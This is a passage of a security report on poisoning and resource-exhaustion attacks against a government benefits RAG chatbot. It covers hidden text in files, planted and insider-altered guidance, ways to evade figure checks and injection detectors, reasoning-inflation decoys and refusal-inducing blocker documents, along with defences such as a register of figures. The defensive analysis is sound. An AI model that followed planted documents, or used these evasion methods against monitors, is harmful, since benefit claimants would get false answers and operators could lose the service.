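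A document can give a chatbot text that people reading it don't see. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a compliance report that has a false security certification in text formatted as hidden and a false approval in the description attached to a drawing. Extraction tools passed the hidden text on as ordinary content. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) covers PDFs, where even the fonts can make the extracted characters differ from the visible ones.

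Hidden text still has to meet both conditions, but it can get past human reviewers and users. A user who follows the chatbot's link to check the answer will find a page that looks correct and does not show the claim.

A chatbot can also miss part of a document without any attacker being involved. According to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, extractors that read only the main body of a Word document drop its footnotes, headers and text boxes. If a leaflet puts an exception for students in a footnote, the chatbot may never receive it.

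| Attack | What the attacker adds | Models or software tested | Data and trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Five texts per question | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two LLaMA-2 and three Vicuna models | Natural Questions and HotpotQA (Wikipedia), MS MARCO (web pages); 100 questions from each | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | One text per question | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Same datasets; 100 questions from each, averaged over ten runs | 84–98% |
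| ToxicRAG | One text per question | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B | Small samples of the same datasets; 100 questions from each, one run | 61–91% |
| Phantom | One document per trigger word | Gemma 2B and 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B | MS MARCO; six trigger words, 25 questions for each, three runs | 67–100% for refusals, 80–96% for hostile opinions |
| Hidden text | A manipulated file | Five document loaders | 357 combinations of technique, format and loader | 74% |

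### From the laboratory to a working service

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, argue that the earlier experiments left out two conditions of real use. Real systems cut documents into chunks, but the texts in the usual datasets are short enough to stay whole. If a cut falls in the middle of a planted text, the words that match the question may end up in one chunk and the false answer in another. Real users also phrase questions in their own way, and even slight rephrasing could halve the success of earlier attacks. An operator who tests a chatbot with those attacks may overestimate its safety.

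The researchers then built an attack that copes with both. They trained a small language model to write the planted texts and rewarded it for fluent prose, retrieval by several search methods, success on rephrased questions, and having at least one half of the text still work after a random cut. They tested the attack on a system that used chunks of 128 tokens and passed three of them to the model. With Llama 3 8B answering questions about Harry Potter, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, against 54% for the best earlier attack. Rephrasing the questions lowered its success rate by 7%, compared with 40% to 50% for the other attacks. The planted texts averaged 31 words.

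Chunking and rephrasing therefore give little protection against an attacker who uses current methods. They may give even less on GOV.UK Chat, which splits pages at their headings, so a short false statement under one heading would normally stay in one piece.

*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* raises the related objection that most attacks unrealistically require knowing the user's query. This is a fair objection for a general assistant, but a benefits chatbot gets the same few hundred questions all year, which makes them easier to predict. The government published one of them in the press release for the chatbot's launch.

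Most of the experiments used questions with one brief answer, because software can mark those automatically. The results therefore apply most directly to dates, amounts and telephone numbers, which are also what a fraudster would want to change. In one demonstration, Hu and colleagues made a system give out a false phone number.

Eligibility answers are usually longer and contain many conditions. A planted text might alter one condition in an otherwise correct answer, and these success rates do not cover that case. On open questions about controversial topics, Confundo raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 60% with the model Qwen3 8B, while earlier attacks built for that purpose reached at most 10%. In a separate test that counted any fabricated or irrelevant answer, the rate rose from 6% to 98%.

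**Genuine documents that disagree.** Simple attacks succeed much less often when the top-k contains more correct texts. When Zhang and colleagues added correct texts, the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one planted text fell from 69% to 14%. CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%, presumably because its planted text already explains why the other sources disagree. Passing more chunks to the model did not help by itself, since CorruptRAG succeeded about as often with 30 chunks as with five.

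Real document stores often contain few correct texts for a given question. The researchers found that for most of the 50 questions they checked, fewer than three of the top five texts were relevant. A well-edited government site may have even fewer relevant texts per question, because good editors state each rule once.

Most of these studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. They would count a response such as "One page says students cannot apply, but the official guidance says they can." *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) shows that separating answers that mention the false claim from answers that endorse it can change which defence looks best. The error seems modest for older models. When Zou and colleagues marked answers by hand, the measured success rate for attacks on GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

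Repeating an experiment can change the figures far more than that. Zhang and colleagues report that one version of CorruptRAG succeeded against GPT-4o in 85% to 89% of cases. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) ran the same version against the same model, with questions from the same three datasets, and got 36% to 57%. They kept only questions that the chatbot had answered correctly before the attack, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. Any single success rate therefore gives a buyer only a rough indication.

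### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

There are few tests of how added documents change a chatbot's answers. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran the broadest set, trying five attacks on eight models. Their own attack used one planted text of at most 100 words. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the three datasets, with 100 questions from each, for GPT-4o (2024) and three later models.

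| What the planted text does | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG, one text) | 25–44% | 40–66% | 30–46% | 35–49% |
| Adds invented expert support (AuthChain) | 38–67% | 57–72% | 29–47% | 36–49% |
| Instructs the model to give the false answer | 36–59% | 91–99% | 53–57% | 34–43% |
| Calls the correct answer outdated (CorruptRAG) | 36–57% | 80–91% | 69–91% | 46–60% |
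| Names the correct answer and explains it away (DenialRAG) | 41–61% | 62–77% | 31–44% | 48–60% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o under every attack and on every dataset. GPT-5.5 resisted most of the attacks better than GPT-5.2 did, but a text that presented the false answer as an update still worked at least 69% of the time. Because a newer model may not be more resistant, an upgrade is a reason to repeat the tests.

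A more capable model can be easier to mislead. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads a falsehood over several documents that the model has to combine. The attack succeeded 88% of the time on Gemini Flash but 46% on Llama 2 7B, a much smaller and older model that often failed to connect the documents. Confundo succeeded between 86% and 92% of the time on the models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested five models on 15 scenarios each, using planted documents that explained how to bypass security controls. The rates ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. They measure $g$ alone, because the planted documents went straight into the prompt. They also partly measure whether a model will repeat dangerous advice, which it may refuse to do for reasons that would not apply to a wrong deadline.

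Of these studies, only Thornton's reports a result for Claude, the model family behind GOV.UK Chat. Software that searched Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers for the attacker's instructions found them in at least seven of the 15 scenarios. A second model, used to judge whether the answers were unsafe, flagged one.

None of these results cover the leading models as of December 2026. Any resistance to these attacks may also not carry over to government questions, because the test questions are mostly about settled facts that are in a large model's training data. When Zhurekbay and colleagues added a defence that has the model compare the retrieved texts with its own knowledge, no attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded more than 12% of the time. A model trained before Ardenshire created its hardship grant would have no knowledge of the grant to compare with the texts. GOV.UK Chat also instructs its model to answer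 only from the guidance it has been given.

### What makes a government store harder or easier to poison

Editorial control over what enters the store is the strongest obstacle to these attacks. They all start with the attacker's text already in the store, so the laboratory success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting it into a closed store like GOV.UK Chat's. A store that includes crawled council pages or consultation responses is much closer to what the researchers assumed.

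Ranking by document type should also help, provided that the publishing system sets the type and the text's author cannot. A consultation response that imitates the wording of official guidance would still get the lower weight given to consultation responses. The evidence for this is indirect. Hu and colleagues' attack still succeeded 78% of the time when they added a second ranking step, but that step ranked texts by relevance, which a planted text can imitate. Ranking by type does not protect against someone who edits a genuine guidance page.

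An attacker could build a rough copy of GOV.UK Chat and try out a text before planting it, because GOV.UK's pages are public and Amazon sells the Titan embedding model commercially. They would have to guess the current prompts and ranking weights. In a test on 156,777 documents from a network security company, Thornton found that texts prepared for other collections never appeared in the results, while texts prepared with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second. The test had only three scenarios, but it suggests that testing texts beforehand is worth an attacker's time.

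A chatbot is most vulnerable to planted text on topics that only one page covers. If only one genuine chunk answers the question, a planted text competes with that chunk alone, because the other top-k results are about something else. New schemes are especially exposed, because the model has no training data on them and few pages mention them.

A team can find these topics before an attacker does by running the few hundred most common questions through the search and counting how many of the returned chunks support the correct answer to each. In Ardenshire, the question about students and the hardship grant would have one of the lowest counts because only one official paragraph answers it, and any of the crawled council websites can add a different answer.

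## Altered figures in genuine official documents

An attacker with an editor's login, whether stolen or their own, can alter the agency's existing guidance instead of adding a false page. For example, they could change the income limit for a hardship grant from £18,500 to £15,800. The chatbot will then tell some eligible people that they earn too much, and the page linked under the answer will show the same wrong limit.

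Research on poisoning mostly leaves out altered figures in genuine documents. *InceptionRAG*, for example, assumes that attackers can add documents but cannot edit or delete existing ones. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) is an exception, and proposes a defence for US government chatbots that checks the figures themselves.

### Why the usual checks pass the page

On GOV.UK, a second editor normally publishes an editor's draft, but GDS's *Publish standard content types* describes a "force publish" option for urgent cases, which lets editors publish their own changes if they give a reason. The change goes live within five minutes, and the software flags the page as "not reviewed" until an editor approves it. If the editor marks the update as minor and writes no change note, subscribers get no email.

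A change log may not reveal the edit either. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) checked 232 official datasets for undisclosed changes. They found substantial alterations in 114, only 15 of which recorded the change, according to the extract in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025). Most of the changes replaced the word "gender" with "sex", probably to comply with a presidential directive. This was not fraud, but it shows that people with authorised access can change official records without logging it.

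The altered page ranks high for relevance because it has always been the best match for the question. In the earlier formula, $r$ is already high, and $g$ probably is too, since the model may have no other text on the point. A digital signature would not expose the change, because it proves which account approved a document, and here the account is genuine. Patil states formally that a defence that checks only signatures is no better than none against an insider with a valid signing key. A filter for hidden instructions would also find nothing, as with the false maternity pay deadline.

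### How little a number moves an embedding

Many proposed defences look for texts whose embeddings seem out of place. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Patil took 12 passages in the style of government guidance and changed one figure at a time to make 174 pairs. The mean similarity between original and altered passages was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another.

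The size of the change made almost no difference to the similarity. In one pair, a standard deduction (the amount US taxpayers can subtract from their income before it is taxed) rose from $22,500 to $72,500, and the similarity was still 0.9998. A check that flagged pairs with a similarity below 0.95 would have caught none of the 174.

Patil also offers a proof that this must happen with any embedding model that pools its token vectors. Suppose that the model computes a vector for each of a document's $n$ tokens and averages them to get the embedding $\eta(d)$. If the changed number occupies $t$ tokens, and each of their vectors moves by at most $B$, then

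$$\|\eta(d') - \eta(d)\| \le \frac{t}{n} \cdot B.$$

For a two-token number in a passage of 200 tokens, the embedding could move by at most a hundredth of $B$, whether the change was \$1 or \$50,000. But the proof assumes that the vectors of all the other tokens stay the same. Modern embedding models are transformers, which compute each token's vector from the text around it, so a new number changes the other vectors too. When every token's vector can change, the factor $t/n$ disappears and the formula no longer guarantees a small shift.

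The evidence for the blind spot is therefore experimental, and other researchers have found much the same. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers, they did no better than guessing.

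In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models on physical measurements. Two widely used models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. Models with a stronger general reputation were not clearly better, so upgrading may not solve the problem. None of the three studies tested Titan, the embedding model in GOV.UK Chat.

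An operator can detect the edit without embeddings. GOV.UK Chat's indexing program already compares new chunks with stored ones, so it can pick up a single changed digit. Deciding whether the change is legitimate is harder, because editors change pages all day.

### Checking the figure itself

Suppose an insider changes the standard deduction for a single filer from $15,000 to $15,500. RAGShield handles the altered passage in three steps:

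1. **Extract the claim.** Pattern-matching software finds the amount and works out what it refers to. If a sentence does not name its subject, the software borrows one from a neighbouring sentence. The result has four parts: standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars.
2. **Compare it across sources.** The software looks up the same item in a registry of claims from other sources and calculates $\kappa$, the share that agree. Three sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, so $\kappa = 0/3 = 0$. RAGShield marks the claim as suspicious, blocks the passage and gives the model one with the agreed figure instead.
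3. **Check the calendar.** The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), normally announces new amounts in October or November, and they take effect on 1 January. A change at any other time raises a flag, even if the sources agree.

Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications. The 430 attacks raised a figure by $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or lowered it by about 3% to imitate the previous year's value. RAGShield detected all of them, while 81.6% got past a check that used only embeddings. (These rates measure whether an altered passage got past the check; no chatbot answered questions in this test.)

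The perfect score is due in large part to the choice of targets. The publications contained 199 different figures, and Patil attacked only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. When a figure appears only once, RAGShield usually has nothing to compare it with, so it labels the figure "unverified" and lets it through. This would happen with the income limit for Ardenshire's grant, and with many figures on any site whose editors state each rule only once.

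The registry also came from the same publications as the passages under test. Patil's definition of independent sources requires different publication channels, but two passages can come from two sections of one booklet, and an insider who edits both defeats the comparison. In a separate test with a smaller registry, detection fell to 45.8% when all three sources were corrupt. With three clean sources it was 83.3%, below the minimum of 99.5% that Patil's formula gives for three sources.

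Patil then tried seven ways to disguise a figure from the extraction software, and detection fell to 69.1% over 139 attempts. Three of the disguises, including writing the number out in words, worked every time, and the other four never worked. An attacker who had read the paper would use one of the three that worked. Patil argues that a disguised figure is also harder for the chatbot to repeat, but current models have little trouble with a number written in words.

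False alarms could be the bigger obstacle in daily use. Patil reports none, but the test used 100 Wikipedia passages in which RAGShield found no government figures to check. Ordinary guidance often gives last year's rate beside this year's, or a total beside its parts, and Patil did not measure how often RAGShield would block such pages.

The remaining tests are small. Patil rebuilt three rival defences from their published descriptions and ran them on 100 attacks. Each missed 88 to 90. In the only test where a language model answered questions, TinyLlama, a very small model, got all eight wrong without RAGShield and seven right with it. All the figures extracted from the IRS publications were amounts or percentages, so the main result does not cover deadlines or telephone numbers.

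Comparing figures directly still makes more sense than comparing embeddings. What RAGShield lacks is a dependable record of the right answer.

### Figures that used to be right

A change in the law has since made Patil's own example out of date. In October 2024 the IRS (2024) announced a standard deduction of $15,000 for a single filer in 2025. A law signed on 4 July 2025 raised it to $15,750 for the same year, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. RAGShield's calendar would have flagged the true figure, because July is outside the usual period. Its comparison across sources could also have blocked the correct passage and substituted an outdated one, because most sources would have given $15,000 until they were updated.

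The 2024 announcement is still online under a notice that it is historical, but a chunk from the middle of the page could omit that notice. Patil's eight-question test contains a similar mistake. It treats $18,000 as the true value for the annual gift tax exclusion and $19,000 as the false one, but the IRS gives $18,000 for 2024 and $19,000 for 2025.

Outdated figures mislead people even without an attacker. When the magazine Entrepreneur asked New York City's business chatbot for the minimum wage, the chatbot gave $15 an hour instead of the correct $16. The error could have come from an old page or the model's training. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the city planned to shut the chatbot down.

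Search does little to keep old figures out. If a rule changes from 30 days to 60, the two versions are almost equally similar to the question, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. In tests reported in *HoH* (2025), search engines returned outdated passages slightly more often than current ones.

Models often follow a document they are given, even when it is wrong. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases where official advice or rules had changed, then gave models one outdated document for questions they had answered correctly without it. Even without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model changed 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%, which matters for GOV.UK Chat because its prompt gives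 a similar instruction. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

Dates on documents helped only a little. In a further test on 50 changes, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and varied only the date on which the model had to answer, and the models barely adjusted. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) similarly found that storing the period for which each fact was valid reduced errors caused by outdated facts from 15–40% to at most 3.3% on four sets of questions about software that changes over time.

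If an attacker restores last year's rate, the page will look exactly like one that someone forgot to update. The operator can find either error, without knowing which it is, by checking the stored figure against a dated, authoritative record of what is in force today. This check has to run after every edit to catch tampering, and on each day when a figure starts or stops applying to catch pages that nobody updated.

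### A register of high-harm figures

A team can build that record now, without waiting for better extraction software. It needs a list of the figures that would do most harm if they were wrong, each with an owner and an authoritative source. The harm formula from the threat model gives the order, and thirty figures would be a reasonable start. Part of Ardenshire's register might look like this:

| Figure | Correct value | In force | Owner | Authoritative source |
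|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship grant: income limit | £18,500 a year | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 | Head of grants policy | Signed grant regulations |
| Hardship grant: application dates | 5 to 14 January 2027 | This year's round only | Head of grants policy | Minister's signed notice |
| Disability payment: weekly rate | £94.20 | 6 April 2026 to 5 April 2027 | Benefit rates team | Annual order setting the rates |
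| Benefits helpline | 01632 960417 | Until replaced; owner confirms monthly | Contact centre manager | Telephone contract |

GDS has built something similar to save editors' time. Its Content Block Manager stores a figure once and inserts it into every page that uses it. In April 2025 it updated the Basic State Pension rate in 11 places on four pages, according to GDS's *Testing a new GOV.UK publishing application* (2026). Each record includes a lead organisation, an edit history and a list of the pages affected. The tool is in private beta and limited to pension rates and contact details, according to GDS's *Content blocks*, and it does not work in PDFs.

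Such a tool should leave fewer outdated figures, but it would also let an attacker change every page at once with one false entry. Comparing pages would not reveal the error, because they would all show the same figure. The register that the chatbot relies on should therefore be outside the publishing system, under separate accounts. Its owner should copy the values from the legal source, and a colleague should confirm them. Emergency changes like the one in July 2025 then need no exception, because the owner updates the register when the law changes and uses the calendar as a reminder to check for new values.

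Software can search the store for each registered item and compare the values it finds with those in the register. It should look for numbers written as words as well as digits. People should also read the few dozen most important pages. Before the check blocks anything, the team should run it on the existing store and count the false alarms. The register can also supply the correct answers for canary questions, which test the live chatbot.

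If an edited page contradicts the register, the safest response is to keep the previous version in the index until the owner decides. If a value has expired and the owner has not entered a new one, the chatbot should give the helpline number instead of a figure. In Ardenshire, the page with the £15,800 limit would be kept out of the index, and the alert would go to the head of grants policy as well as the editor whose account made the change.

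## How attackers use up compute, quota and money

Anyone who can ask a chatbot a question can make its operator pay for the answer. An attacker can take Ardenshire Benefits Helper offline during the ten-day application period for the hardship grant without a login or access to the document store. The traffic required depends on how much processing each question requires and which of the service's limits is reached first.

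### What one question costs

The cost of one model call grows roughly in line with the number of tokens involved. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, write it as

$$C_{\text{req}} \approx \kappa\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{rp}} + L_{\text{out}}),$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost per token, $L_{\text{in}}$ the number of tokens the model reads and $L_{\text{out}}$ the number in its answer. $L_{\text{rp}}$ counts reasoning tokens, which some models generate while working out an answer, before the answer itself. Users often don't see them, but someone has to pay for them.

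A chatbot makes several calls for each question, and model hosts generally charge more for a token that the model writes than for one it reads. For $N$ questions with $m$ calls each, the bill is

$$C = N \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big( p_{\text{in}} I_j + p_{\text{out}} (R_j + O_j) \big).$$

Call $j$ reads $I_j$ tokens and writes $R_j$ reasoning tokens and $O_j$ answer tokens, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two prices. (The formula leaves out the embedding call, which adds very little.)

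Suppose that Ardenshire's chatbot makes the same four calls as GOV.UK Chat, without reasoning, and that tokens cost £2 per million read and £10 per million written. The token counts below are also invented.

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | 500 | 10 | 0.11p |
| Routing | 700 | 20 | 0.16p |
| Answer | 4,000 | 400 | 1.20p |
| Output guardrail | 1,000 | 20 | 0.22p |
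| **Whole question** | 6,200 | 450 | 1.69p |

At 10,000 questions a day, the daily bill comes to £169, or about 1.7p a question. A crude jailbreak attempt costs only 0.11p if the input guardrail blocks it before the other calls start. An attacker therefore costs the operator most by flooding the chatbot with polite questions about benefits, which guardrails are not meant to block.

### Capacity, quota and budget

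An attacker can exhaust any one of three limits without exhausting the others. Processing capacity is the number of questions the system can work on at once. The supplier's quota is the number of requests or tokens the supplier accepts in a given period, often a minute. The budget is what the public body can spend in a month or a year.

When capacity runs out, people wait. When the quota runs out, the supplier rejects requests, so some people get an error message while others get a normal answer. When the budget runs out, somebody has to find more money or switch the service off.

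**Capacity.** A standard result from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the number of questions in progress. If $\lambda$ questions arrive each second and each takes $W$ seconds on average, then on average

$$L = \lambda W$$

questions are in progress. At GOV.UK Chat's average of 10.7 seconds, ten questions a second would mean 107 in progress. If one question in ten takes seven times as long, the average time rises to $0.9 \times 10.7 + 0.1 \times 74.9 = 17.1$ seconds, and the number in progress rises to about 171.

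If the figure of "seven times as long" comes from a sevenfold rise in tokens, it assumes that time grows in proportion to tokens. Time usually grows less than that, because the search and the guardrail checks take as long as before. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, gives a correction. If an attack multiplies the time of one stage by $A$, and that stage normally takes a share $f$ of the total, the whole process takes $1 + f(A-1)$ times as long. If writing the answer accounts for 60% of the 10.7 seconds, a sevenfold increase in that stage makes the whole question take 4.6 times as long. About 146 questions would then be in progress instead of 171.

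If the system can handle 150 questions at once and each takes an average of 17.1 seconds, it finishes at most 8.8 questions a second. Ten arrive every second, so the queue grows by more than 70 questions a minute. To reach the limit of 150, an attacker would have to add four ordinary questions a second to the normal ten, but only one every 1.7 seconds if each took seven times as long to answer.

Waiting times start to climb before a service reaches its limit, because questions arrive unevenly. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a system that handles easy cases on the user's device and sends hard ones to a shared cloud service. The attack roughly doubled the load on the cloud. When the cloud was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile waiting time for ordinary requests rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

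**Quota.** Ten questions a second, at 6,650 tokens each, need almost four million tokens a minute. Whether a quota of four million covers them depends on how the supplier counts. GOV.UK Chat gets its models through Amazon's Bedrock platform. An operator that relies on a host like this should check three points in the host's current documentation:

- whether a token that the model writes counts for more than one it reads
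- whether reasoning tokens and failed requests count
- whether the host sets aside the longest permitted answer when a request arrives and returns the unused part afterwards.

Counting the maximum permitted answer length against the quota can reduce capacity even without an attack. If the answer call normally writes 400 tokens but the operator permits 4,000, a host that counts the maximum would set aside 10,250 tokens for each question, and the same quota would cover 390 questions a minute instead of about 600. Automatic retries make a shortage worse, because software that resends each rejected request twice can triple demand just when the quota has run out.

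**Budget.** An attacker can use up the budget without reaching either of the other limits. If Ardenshire has £6,000 a month for its model, ten questions a second would spend it in about ten hours. One question a second would take about four days, and users would probably notice nothing until the money was gone.

### Floods and very long inputs

An attacker can flood a chatbot with requests using only a script and enough machines or accounts, without knowing anything about language models. This is the most likely attack on a chatbot that people can use without signing in, and the easiest to spot because it raises traffic. The other attacks increase the work per question, so they can stay within a limit that only counts requests.

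Very long inputs are the weakest of these attacks, because a model reads text faster and more cheaply than it writes it. Part of the work grows with the square of the input's length, because the model relates each token to the others, but a character limit on the question box keeps each message short.

An attacker can get round that limit by continuing one long chat. If each exchange adds 500 tokens and the answer call processes the whole history every time, asking twenty questions in one chat uses 95,000 more input tokens than asking them in separate chats. This raises the cost from 34p to 53p.

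Long inputs and outputs also take up memory, because the hardware keeps intermediate results for every token so far while a request is in progress. An operator that runs its own model may run out of this memory before anything else. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Fill and Squeeze, in which the attacker fills the memory so that the system has to delay or interrupt other people's requests. In their tests, the wait for the first word of an answer grew by a factor of 20 to 280. Long outputs alone did less damage than filling the memory directly.

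### Outputs that do not end and reasoning that goes on

A model stops writing when it generates an end marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. If the marker had the same probability $p$ at every step, the average output would be $1/p$ tokens long. A probability of 0.25% would give an average of 400 tokens, and an attacker who lowered it to 0.05% would raise the average to 2,000. Real probabilities change from step to step, but the attacker still aims to keep the end marker unlikely.

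*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for attacks that make a model produce excessively long outputs. One program evolved sequences of three to seven word-like tokens, keeping those that led to the longest outputs. A second program learned by trial and error to write prompt openings that would produce outputs of a given target length. The second program made Phi-3, a small model, produce outputs that averaged 2.7 times its context window, the amount of text it is built to handle at once. In 46% of trials, the output reached the benchmark's length limit.

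The researchers gave the model bare text to continue. A RAG chatbot surrounds the user's input with its own instructions and several retrieved chunks, so these openings would probably be much less effective.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that relies only on what any customer of a model host can see. The attack program sent a prompt, measured the length of the reply and used that length to choose the next prompt. A 100-token prompt has too many possible variations to search directly, so the program varied a much shorter list of numbers and translated it into words. The resulting prompts drew excessively long outputs from commercial models in the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families.

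To measure the effect on other users, the researchers set up their own server with 16 processors. Five requests a minute made responses up to 100 times slower and cut the server's throughput to as little as 1% of normal. A large commercial host has far more hardware to absorb such requests, but a public body that runs its own model on one or two servers, perhaps for privacy, has a setup much closer to the one in the experiment.

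Reasoning models are more exposed because the amount of reasoning varies with the question and can be very large. Liu and colleagues trained one model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that keep other models reasoning. Generating long replies to calculate its reward would slow training more as the prompts improved, so the researchers used a small network that predicts the length of the reasoning from the target model's internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds.

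Ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, produced 18,759 tokens on average in response to these prompts, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries. A monitor that checked both the prompt and the output missed 98.4% of the attacks. In a simulation with 10% malicious traffic and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response, the malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the system completed.

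In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a few words at the start of a model's output can lengthen the rest of it. They optimised a prefix to the user's question so that the model opens with a phrase of doubt, such as saying it needs to add a twist. The prefix also keeps the model's attention on that phrase whenever the reasoning reaches a word like "wait", and keeps the choice of each next token uncertain. The largest increase in response length was 31.5 times, on a set of school maths problems, for an attacker with access to the model's parameters. Without that access, the largest was 18.5 times. A typical attempt would achieve less.

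Attackers can also target a guardrail that runs on a reasoning model. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made the guardrail use 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal. In a service like GOV.UK Chat, the user gets no answer until the checks have finished, so a slow guardrail would delay even a short answer.

### Why the headline multiples mislead

Gu and colleagues warn that when an attack makes the output run to the configured limit, the published multiple of normal length mostly reflects that limit. If a normal answer has 400 tokens and the operator permits 1,000, no attack can make it more than 2.5 times as long. The same attack on a system that permits 32,000 could make it 80 times as long. The survey cites a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of their normal output.

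*ReasoningBomb* reports a multiple of 286.7, but this is the output's length divided by that of the attacker's own prompt. The figure of six to seven times is more useful because it compares the output with that of ordinary queries. However, it implies that ordinary queries in those tests already produced about 3,000 tokens, many more than a typical benefits answer.

It is more useful for an operator to calculate the cost of the most expensive answer its limits allow. The next table applies three limits to Ardenshire's answer call, assuming the model generates 100 tokens a second.

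| Limit on the answer call | Largest multiple of normal length | Cost of the whole question | Time to write the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2.5 | 2.3p | 10 seconds |
| 4,000 tokens | 10 | 5.3p | 40 seconds |
| 32,000 tokens | 80 | 33.3p | 5 minutes 20 seconds |

The cost of a question rises more slowly than the length of its answer, because the chatbot still reads the same number of tokens. At the highest limit, an answer 80 times as long makes the question about 20 times as expensive.

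These ceilings hold only if the limit includes reasoning tokens, because a limit on the visible answer alone still lets the reasoning grow. Reaching the limit also harms the user, who may get an answer that cuts off before stating an important condition. If the reasoning uses up the whole allowance, the operator still pays, but the user may get no answer.

### Documents that make other people's questions expensive

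All the attacks above stop when the attacker stops sending questions. With a planted document, ordinary users supply the traffic.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) added a decoy problem to the text that a model reads alongside the user's question. The planted text gives the model a reason to solve the problem first, but requires only a trace of the result in the answer, such as one extra word. The best decoys were long tasks with small steps that the model can check. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

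The best-known result comes from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. OpenAI's o1 normally used about 160 reasoning tokens on each question. With a decoy it used 7,440, 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. On the four other sets of questions, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens under attack, but this was only 6 to 13 times its normal use because those questions took more reasoning to begin with.

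At Ardenshire's prices, an increase from 160 to 7,440 reasoning tokens would raise the cost of a question from just under 2p to about 9p. The delay for users would be more noticeable than the cost to the operator, since generating the extra tokens would take 73 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

The attack had less effect on other models. Claude 3.7 went from 140 to 2,870 reasoning tokens on the SQuAD questions and from 340 to 1,710 on FreshQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used more under attack, about 3,900. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but a fair comparison would also need the number of tokens Claude Fable 5 uses without an attack.

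Tools that detect hidden instructions may miss the decoy because it looks like a harmless puzzle. The researchers tried three products meant to catch malicious prompts, and none flagged it.

The attack is harder to carry out on a RAG chatbot than in these tests, where the researchers put the decoy directly into the model's input. In a real service, the search would have to return the decoy, and chunking would have to keep the puzzle and its instructions together. The service would also have to use a model that can reason before it answers, with that feature switched on.

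Other researchers have included the search step in their attacks. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called RA-ICA, in which planted documents raised token use by up to 13.1 times and succeeded in more than 90% of cases, while the answers stayed intact. *CODE* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for leaving out the link between retrieval and reasoning, and uses contradictions in the document store to prolong the reasoning. A store that holds both last year's rate and this year's might cause some of the same delay without an attacker.

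### Documents that silence the chatbot

A blocker document makes the chatbot decline a question it could otherwise answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) uses PoisonedRAG's two-part design but replaces the false answer with text that leads the model to refuse, for example by replying that it lacks the information.

The researchers tried three ways to write this text: a direct instruction, a draft by GPT-4, and an automated search. The search changed one token at a time and kept the change that moved the chatbot's reply closest to a refusal. It requires no knowledge of the models involved, and the finished text contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

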